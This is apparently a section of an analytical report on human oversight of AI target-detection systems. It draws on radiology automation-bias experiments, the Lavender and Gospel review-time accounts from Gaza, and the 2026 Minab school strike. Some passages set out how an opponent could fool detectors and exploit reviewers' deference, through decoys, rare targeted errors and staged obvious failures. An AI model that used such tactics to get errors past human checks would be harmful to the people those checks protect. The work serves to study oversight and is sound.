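### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

In their experiment on forged mammograms, Zhou and colleagues did not show radiologists the diagnostic program's answer, so they could not determine whether radiologists would follow a wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 on unaltered mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their experiment as the clearest estimate of the effect.

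Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
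|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the wrong suggestions stand for the machine's errors, the last column shows the share of errors that specialists caught. Although they could see the image themselves and had received only ten correct suggestions beforehand, they caught between a fifth and just under half of the errors. Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced group still missed more than half.

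The figures may overstate the problem for analysts. They compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the fall could come from losing the help of right suggestions, and the radiologists might have rated some of those mammograms wrongly without any suggestion. BI-RADS also has several neighbouring categories, and a doctor torn between two of them can reasonably let a suggestion settle it. An analyst asked whether a vehicle has a gun barrel has less room for doubt. The figures could also understate the problem, because 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which would have given alert readers far more reason for suspicion than a working system would.

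The radiologists' results differ greatly from the cadets', perhaps partly because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists had the suggestion while they rated the image. Most review queues work like the mammography experiment and show the reviewer the label along with the image.

Later experiments found the same tendency, although not always among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI findings, for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Inexperienced readers rated 19 out of 30 readings of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 out of 30 when they saw those findings. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced group stayed at 19. The last result is encouraging,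 but 30 readings by a few people are not enough to show that experts are immune. The study also tested only false alarms, while the mammography experiment tested another kind of wrong rating.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, describes similar results for chest X-rays and tissue samples. With chest X-rays, clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even when they had been warned that the system was unreliable. With tissue samples, the software improved results overall but led readers into errors on hard cases. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of knee scans in which AI made readers more accurate, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

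The average improvement does not prove that a service's reviewers are checking the software properly. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewers accept everything, the pair will also be right 95 per cent of the time. That may be well above what the reviewers achieved alone, even though they caught none of the software's errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question the premise that a human reader and an AI tool will detect each other's errors.

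Outside radiology, too, evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from accepting a machine's mistakes. PSQH notes that people rely less on technology as they become more experienced and confident in their own decisions, but that growing familiarity with a tool can also lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes. A senior imagery analyst who learned the job before Maven has experience making their own decisions, while a junior analyst who has spent two years clicking through Maven's detections may have mostly experience with the tool.

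### Rejecting a machine that is right

Algorithm aversion can also kill people. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS combat system, which tracks aircraft and missiles, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with their own incorrect judgement.

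The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account. The recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them and believed it was an Iranian fighter. On that account, the crew misread or ignored correct data rather than considering a recommendation and rejecting it. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an attack. Either way, the machine's more accurate information did not help, because the crew had already decided what the aircraft was.

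The Patriot air-defence system produced the opposite failure in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn trace the shootdowns partly to faults in how the system automatically tracked targets and distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Army practice also defaulted to the automated settings, which made a software error more likely to lead to a launch.

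*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of AEGIS. It concludes that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and procedures, and that these choices can build automation bias into the work. It also warns that even successful efforts to reduce the bias can leave room for accidents when people are under stress. Three shootdowns cannot show which service's approach was safer, but they do show that urging people to trust the machine less is not enough. An intelligence service that told its reviewers to reject anything doubtful would report fewer false launchers but also miss some real ones.

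Catch rates can hide the loss of correct detections. Suppose 1,000 detections contain 20 errors, and reviewers who have become suspicious reject 18 of the errors and 98 of the 980 correct detections. Their catch rate is 90 per cent, but they have discarded more than five correct detections for every error they caught, which would benefit an opponent.

### What changes when an opponent chooses the errors

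Ordinary errors often come with a warning, such as a low confidence score, a hazy picture, or a pair of lorry types that the analyst knows the model confuses. An error caused by an adversary may come with a high score on a clear picture, affect the one item that matters, and follow months of good output. These differences affect the reviewer's willingness to disagree with the model, and existing experiments cover each of them only in part.

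High model confidence is the least studied of these factors in military experiments. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that a model given unfamiliar input may keep making confident predictions instead of failing safely, and that a busy doctor may then stop considering alternatives. The aircraft experiments varied only what participants heard about the system's testing, not how confident the system was about a particular aeroplane. Cadets switched answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they heard that the system had been tested extensively, against 4.6 per cent otherwise. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a good sign, because the cadets responded to evidence of quality. The same habit would work against them during an attack, because a system can pass extensive tests on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures made to fool it.

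*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked medical residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Those who changed a rating gave a mixture of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Those who changed only their level of confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. If analysts behave similarly, a confident wrong label would sometimes change a doubtful reviewer's conclusion. It would also remove the doubt from the report, so later readers would have no reason to look again.

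The experiments resemble an attack most closely in their choice of items. In ordinary use, software fails more often on hard pictures, where people are also weakest. In the aircraft experiments, wrong recommendations were assigned at random, so they fell on clear and obscured aircraft alike. An attack that misleads only the software can likewise put an obviously wrong label on an easy picture, which gives the reviewer strong grounds for overruling it. The estimates above of 35 and 10 per cent for people who abandoned a right answer suggest that many reviewers will overrule such a label, but some will not.

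Opponents would often prefer to make something dangerous look harmless, and the evidence on this kind of error is thinner. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that deference is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If that holds for analysts, they would be less likely to correct software that labels a launcher "civilian lorry" than software that labels a lorry "launcher", even if both cases entered the review queue. The aneurysm experiment tested only false alarms.

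A wrong answer from software can be more dangerous than no answer. In one simulation of an industrial control room, participants used a decision aid that was perfect for several trials and then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. The wrong answer reduced their accuracy much more than losing the aid did. People who lose the aid know that they have to work the problem out for themselves. The simulation does not cover a detector that misses an object while appearing to work normally, because its users would not know that the advice was missing.

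The runs of correct output in experiments are far shorter than those an opponent could exploit. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions, the control-room experimenters gave participants several perfect trials, and the aircraft experimenters gave none. An analyst who has worked with a detector for a year may have seen tens of thousands of correct labels. The reviews by Goddard and colleagues and by Lyell and Coiera suggest that people defer more as a good record lengthens, but they do not establish how much more, or whether the effect levels off after the first few dozen correct outputs.

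The earlier arithmetic shows why a good record is such a useful cover. The reviewer who was right 84 per cent of the time had reason to give way to software that was right 98 per cent of the time, because in a disagreement the software was right nine times out of ten. Now suppose that, in one valley, an opponent has made the software wrong about half of the vehicles. The same calculation gives

0.50 × 0.16 / (0.50 × 0.16 + 0.50 × 0.84) = 0.16

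so the software is now right in only 16 per cent of disagreements. The reviewer should switch from nearly always giving way to nearly always holding firm, but nothing on the screen has changed. A run of disagreements in one place is probably the earliest sign the reviewer will get, and a reviewer who settles each disagreement in the software's favour and moves on will never notice the run.

An opponent could also exploit aversion. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. An opponent could therefore arrange obvious failures, such as crude decoys that software reports as launchers and any analyst can recognise as plywood. After rejecting 40 of these in a week, analysts might start rejecting real launchers as well. No published experiment appears to have tested this on analysts, and a service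 could not easily detect the problem from the rejections alone, because they would look like the work of alert reviewers.

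## Time per decision and the rarity of errors

A reviewer who has the right picture, can interpret it and is willing to overrule the software still needs time to look. Detection software can multiply the number of items awaiting review within weeks, but training an analyst takes years. Unless the intelligence service finds more reviewers or reviews fewer items, each item gets less time. People also become worse at noticing errors when errors are rare, and errors caused by an opponent may be very rare.

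### How volume shortens the look

The table shows the labour a service would need to review 1,000 proposed targets in one day if its analysts did nothing else during their shifts.

| Time spent on each target | Total hours | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 625 |

An analyst with 20 minutes can compare the image with an older one, look for tracks and check data from a second sensor, but an analyst with 20 seconds can do little more than confirm that the box drawn by the AI contains a vehicle.

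The real numbers would be higher, because reviewers also spend time on the detections they reject. In the earlier example of missile launchers, the detector flagged 189 vehicles to find 90 launchers. At that ratio, a service would have to review 2,100 detections to get 1,000 targets, and at 20 minutes per detection it would need 88 people.

The number of targets an army strikes in a day does not show how long anyone spent reviewing them, because armies prepare many targets months or years in advance. Spread over 250 working days, 333 hours of review comes to 80 minutes a day, which one analyst could manage. On the day of the strikes, someone still has to confirm that each file is current, and even two minutes per target would take five people. A file that nobody rechecks can become outdated, as may have happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

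Time pressure is therefore greatest for targets that an army finds during the fighting, such as moving launchers and new targets that software proposes after the prepared list runs out.

### What is known about review times in Gaza

*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation also published by the NZ Herald, describes how, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) drew on a database of targets compiled over years. When the list ran low, the IDF kept up the pace of bombing by using software called Habsora, or "the Gospel". Habsora searches intercepts, satellite pictures and social networks, and proposes the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds the approved targets to the list. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said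 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the software produced 100 a day.

Another program, Lavender, scores how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, using signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets of all kinds by mid-December.

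The best-known claim about review time comes from Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Four of them said that the Lavender software had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces his report that the army let officers adopt these lists without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen each person or examining the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. An officer quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*, possibly the same one, gave the same figure and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a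 human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The IDF rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, but it did not say how long these examinations take or address the 20-second claim.

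Dwoskin's investigation, published eight months after Abraham's, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

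Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in a footnote that calls the reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The Post's account partly supports them, since three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds and commanders did set the rules. But it also repeats the claim that reviewers checked only that the target was male, which could easily be done in 20 seconds. The article is better evidence that review times varied widely than that the shortest reviews never happened.

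Nobody outside the IDF appears to have seen records of the time spent on each target. It is still unclear whether 20 seconds was one officer's habit or common practice, how long the loosest rules lasted, and how many strikes followed such checks. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers", although the earlier passage was about one source. The two sides also disagree about what Lavender is. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test such claims without access to the IDF's systems.

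If 20-second checks were common, a staff shortage only partly explains them. Spending 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names would take 12,333 hours, or about 41 hours for each of the 300 soldiers, which is roughly one working week. Not all of the soldiers were vetting names, and they also had buildings to check, but commanders still seem to have had some choice about how hurried the checks would be.

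What officers check can matter more than how long they take. Confirming that a target is male does not show whether he is the right man. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 men would contain 3,700 errors, and even a careful check of this kind would correct almost none of them. An officer would still have approved every strike, which would satisfy a rule requiring human approval of each target.

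### Pace and staffing in the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Patricia Brennan, an air force officer, writes in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that they struck more than 13,000 within 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 after one month. These figures imply averages of about 340 and 430 targets a day, respectively, in line with the 300 to 500 a day that Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) attributes to CSIS for the period after the first three weeks.

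CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. If the same number of reviewers did all their work that day, 20 minutes per target would have become two, though probably neither condition held exactly. O'Connor cites a report that by July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, which suggests that much of the campaign struck targets already on a list rather than ones found along the way. An exhausted list is also concerning, because in Gaza the shortage of prepared targets came before the reliance on software.

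Cooper has said that AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how, and how much, the forces used Maven and similar tools. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. The public record on Iran therefore contains strike counts and opinions, but no measurement of how long reviews took.

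In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) says that 20 people with Maven matched an Iraq war cell that drew on 2,000. The comparison may count only the members of the Maven cell but everyone who supported the Iraq war cell. Probasco cites no source for it and does not define performance, so a reader cannot tell whether the 20 people made as few mistakes or only worked as fast.

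Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* recast the 2,000 staff as intelligence analysts and said that AI apparently cut the number to about 20 in Iran, but Probasco was describing exercises held before the war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who puts the system's users at more than 100,000. Not all of them review targets, but the figure is a reminder that one small cell does not represent everyone who works on targets.

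Probasco also describes a future goal of army firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 shared them equally, each person would make one decision every 72 seconds. The army might divide the work among many cells, but a service with such a goal should say in advance how much time each decision needs.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

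People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target.

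Part of the tendency to miss rare targets may come from haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), the extra misses largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that the extra misses persisted in harder searches even with that option.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American security officers on simulated bags. These professionals also found threats more reliably when half the bags contained one than when 5 per cent or fewer did.

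The medical evidence comes from conditions closest to those of a working review queue. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the queue. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Because the cases were the same, the difficulty of the images cannot explain the difference. But the later session also took place outside the clinic, where the readers knew they were taking part in a test and no patient was waiting.

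However, an earlier laboratory study, *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003), found no significant effect on readers of chest images when the share of abnormal cases ranged from 2 to 28 per cent. The study measured how well readers separated abnormal images from normal ones, and that score can stay the same when readers become more reluctant to call an image abnormal. An analyst's reluctance to reject a label would not show up in such a score, even though it would let an object wrongly labelled as a launcher pass review.

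Nobody appears to have tested the effect on analysts who review a detector's output. Their task differs from a search because the software has already drawn a box around the object, so giving up too early should matter less. Reluctance to give an unusual answer should still matter, because when the detector is good, the unusual answer is "wrong label". An analyst who has confirmed 200 launchers in a row may need more evidence to reject the next one than they needed in the morning.

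If the laboratory rates applied and an opponent caused ten errors among 1,000 detections, reviewers would miss three and reject seven, which might not seem unusual. If the opponent caused 100 errors, reviewers would miss 16 and reject 84, and somebody would probably ask why there were so many. Causing more errors gets more of them past the reviewers in total, but an opponent who needs one particular decoy to work has a better chance with fewer errors, at 30 per cent instead of 16, and is less likely to alert the service.

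Rarity also weakens the random check of vehicles that the software did not flag, which resembles the laboratory searches more closely. The earlier example assumed that analysts recognise every launcher in their daily sample. If they miss 30 per cent, they find about 1.4 a day during an attack instead of two, and 0.36 a day when there is no attack. The ratio is still about four to one, so the check remains useful as an alarm, but the service would need more days of samples to be confident that an attack was under way.

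### Attention over a long shift

The table at the start of this section assumes one person could make 1,000 decisions of 20 seconds each in 5.6 hours. People who watch for rare events usually get worse at it long before that. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to spend hours watching for faint echoes. His volunteers watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about one signal in six in the first half-hour and about one in four afterwards.

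The task was deliberately dull, and skilled work done at one's own pace may be less tiring. In English breast screening, two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with more than a million women in which the second reader went through some batches in reverse order, so that the two readers would be tired at different points. This made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. Either the readers' attention did not decline much over a batch of a few dozen cases, or reversing the order did too little to offset the decline.

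Watching a drone feed in which nothing happens for hours is much like watching Mackworth's dial. Reviewing a queue of flagged vehicles is more like reading the screening batch, as long as the analyst controls the pace. An analyst who has to clear a fixed number of items before the end of a shift does not control the pace, so the English result is little reassurance in that case.

### The case for letting software look first

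Pierson argues that slow human work is itself a danger. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published her paper in August 2026 without endorsing her views. She says that sensors now generate more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War effort processed in a year, and that no workforce, however skilled, can keep up unaided. She imagines Chinese forces detecting troop movements across a theatre in near-real time while American leaders wait for people to review images one by one.

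According to CSIS, nobody reviewed the footage from some American drones that recorded around the clock in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the alternative to a machine's first look was often no review at all. Speed can also save lives, since a pilot approaching a missile battery is better off with an early warning that might be wrong than with a confirmed one that comes too late. Brennan quotes the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

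The volume of imagery is a strong reason to use machines for detection, but it does little to justify hurried review. Keeping up with one satellite company's imagery by hand would take about 31,000 people, as calculated earlier, while reviewing 1,000 flagged targets a day for 20 minutes each takes 42. A service with too few analysts to search every image can still properly review the targets it intends to bomb. Pierson herself wants to free analysts from scanning so that they can spend their time on judgement.

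The value of speed depends on the target. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes, but a building will still be there tomorrow, so analysts can usually spend another 20 minutes on it with little loss. Feldstein argues that leaders in the Iran campaign confused speed and scale with military victory. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that only copies current military tasks could speed up such errors.

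Pierson presents Israel as a country that had no choice but to adopt automation. But two former senior commanders told Dwoskin that the focus on AI was a significant reason why the attack of 7 October surprised Israel. Under that policy, the signals intelligence unit had cut Arabic specialists, and junior analysts had found it harder to get warnings to the top. The commanders were judging after a disaster and may have opposed the policy, and intelligence failures usually have several causes. Their accounts still describe a harm that a count of targets per day does not measure.

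*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, an early use of Maven. It found no evidence that the software reduced the harm. The increase does not prove that the software was responsible, and Maven has changed a great deal since. But advocates of faster targeting cannot cite the Somalia strikes as proof that automation makes strikes more accurate.

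One of Pierson's proposals would make errors harder to find. She wants satellites to process and filter their own pictures in orbit, partly to send less data to the ground. This would speed up warnings and keep some of the system working if an enemy disrupted communications. But if satellites discard pictures in which their software found nothing, analysts can no longer sample those pictures at random, and the service loses its main way of detecting hidden objects. Sending down a small random share of the unflagged pictures would preserve this check but use some bandwidth.

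Advocates of slower review also lack direct evidence. No published experiment appears to have measured how many induced errors analysts catch in 20 seconds, two minutes and 20 minutes. Among the radiologists who judged forged mammograms, slower reading was not associated with better results. Extra time spent looking at a good decoy may only make the analyst more confident that it is real. The time is more likely to help if the analyst uses it to consult another source.

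## Confirming a finding from independent evidence

An analyst who consults another source can correct the software without noticing that someone tampered with its input. If a plywood launcher looks real in every picture, an agent who walks past it will still see that it is plywood. Intelligence services call this corroboration, and it offers the best chance of catching a decoy that fools everyone who sees the pictures. No published experiment appears to have tested corroboration on analysts whom an opponent was deceiving. The best evidence comes from accounts of two American strikes that went wrong, on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 and on a car in Kabul in 2021.

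### When a second source counts

Evidence is independent only if whatever caused the first error could not also affect it, so a source can be independent of one kind of deception but not another. For example, a radar image is independent of a printed pattern that confuses only the software reading camera images, but not of a metal decoy that the opponent has built to look right to both cameras and radar.

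| Second source | Error it can expose | How the same deception or mistake could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Another sensor, such as radar or infrared | A pattern that confuses only camera software | The decoy has metal surfaces and a heater |
| A newer image | An old label on a site that has changed | The same decoy is still standing |
| An intercepted conversation | A physical disguise | The callers know that someone is listening and stage the talk |
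| A public map or business listing | A civilian site with a military label | The opponent edits the listing |
| A person on the ground | Most disguises meant for cameras overhead | The person works for the opponent or repeats a rumour |

The gain from a second source can be large. Suppose that a first check misses 20 per cent of the software's errors and a second check misses 10 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

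0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

or 2 per cent. Now suppose that in 30 per cent of cases the second check merely repeats the first one's source, perhaps because both analysts look at the same picture. In those cases it catches nothing that the first check missed, and the share becomes

0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.074

or 7.4 per cent, nearly four times as much. Of 1,000 errors, 74 get through instead of 20, and 60 of the 74 come from the cases in which the second check was a repeat.

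Even a perfect second check would let those 60 errors through. If the service halved the share of repeats to 15 per cent and left the second check unchanged, only 47 would get through. Finding a different source can therefore catch more errors than checking the existing one more closely.

The 30 per cent is an average, and an opponent can choose which cases to attack. An opponent who knows that two checks share a weakness will aim at it. For those items the second check adds no protection, and the share of errors that get through returns to 20 per cent.

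Requiring corroboration can also lead a service to discard true findings, because clouds may hide vehicles, crews may stay off the radio, or no agent may live nearby. If a second source is available for only 60 of every 100 real launchers, a service that discards every uncorroborated finding misses the other 40. Reviewers should therefore record whether the second source contradicted the finding or provided no information. Before consulting the source, they should also ask what it would show if the finding were false. For example, a barracks and a school can both be plain two-storey buildings, so another overhead picture of the roof proves little, but a playground beside the building would tell them apart.

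### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10.45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The main account of how it happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials said two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds.

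Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200. Local prosecutors counted 156, including 120 children, according to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* (2026), a Bulgarian article that relays CNN. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker, which also adds up to 156. The Bloomberg investigation reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 dead, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, while Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gives 168 as the minimum for all the dead, so the same number may have been used for both the children and the total. The figure of nearly 200 comes from an earlier Bloomberg report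 in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base, which was still less than 100 yards away. Amnesty International, whose analysis Livingstone cites, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images suggests that Iran had finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

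In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded remarks about them in a digital tool that had no link to the database from which the United States develops targets, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg. Reviewers examined the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

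The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. The Government Accountability Office criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its replacement is years late. Under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, it is still the national database for all target lists and all no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. Comparing the two lists is therefore a weak check, because an entry that records a school as a naval facility can put the school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

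Old imagery, the usual explanation for the error, may not be sufficient. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using pictures last updated seven years earlier. The pictures would therefore date from about 2019, two years after the walls were finished, and should have shown a separate school. Reviewers may have trusted the written entry, or looked at the picture without comparing it with an earlier one. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that without such a comparison they would have had little reason to doubt the label. Other parts of the file were older still. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's finding that much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old.

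Analysts had started to refresh it before the war, beginning with mobile and higher-threat targets. That order was reasonable, but it left the fixed sites largely unverified, and a building's use can change while its position stays the same.

The government's demand for an overwhelming opening attack then shortened the time for finalising targets, officials told Bloomberg. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the aims of the operation. People involved in the inquiry said Maven did much of this work in several minutes. The site entered Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day.

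The same officials said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies in a target's file, but did not explain why. CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts. In CNN's text, carried by the local station KEYT, two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The Bulgarian article adds that the system required a senior officer's approval before such a site could join the strike list.

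Both accounts could be true, since some staff may have waited for a warning from Maven while their superiors dismissed a warning in another program. The sources do not make clear whether the two accounts concern the same software, and outsiders cannot determine this.

A civilian-harm team might have provided a check that did not start from the database. Such teams confirm that targets are military and help draw up no-strike lists (Michigan Public, 2026). The programme behind them dates from 2022 and called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because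 of a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory.

Bloomberg's sources left open whether the team would have caught the error. Current and former officials told Allam that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year, but they were judging all the strikes together. There is still good reason to think it would have helped at Minab, because a planner who maps where civilians gather starts from the town, and a school with about 400 pupils is hard to leave off such a map.

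The easiest evidence to obtain was public. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and that an internet search might have prevented the strike. He also describes a review, normally held 24 to 48 hours before an attack, in which people recheck the targets and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional step under joint doctrine, for this site.

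### What the Pentagon has disclosed

By 27 November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its conclusions on the Iran school strike, ABC Color reported. Investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to wait until after the 3 November elections, though no date was final. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

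In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the blast to an American attack. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, as the laws of war require, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

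The Pentagon also delayed the review it usually conducts after a notable strike. In these reviews, analysts, generally from the Defense Intelligence Agency, compare all available sources to establish what happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that nobody had ordered the review by early July. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Others complained that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews while still launching strikes that the lessons might have improved.

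### Whether people or software failed

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools commonly come to understand them in a way that differs from the contract. Palantir has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

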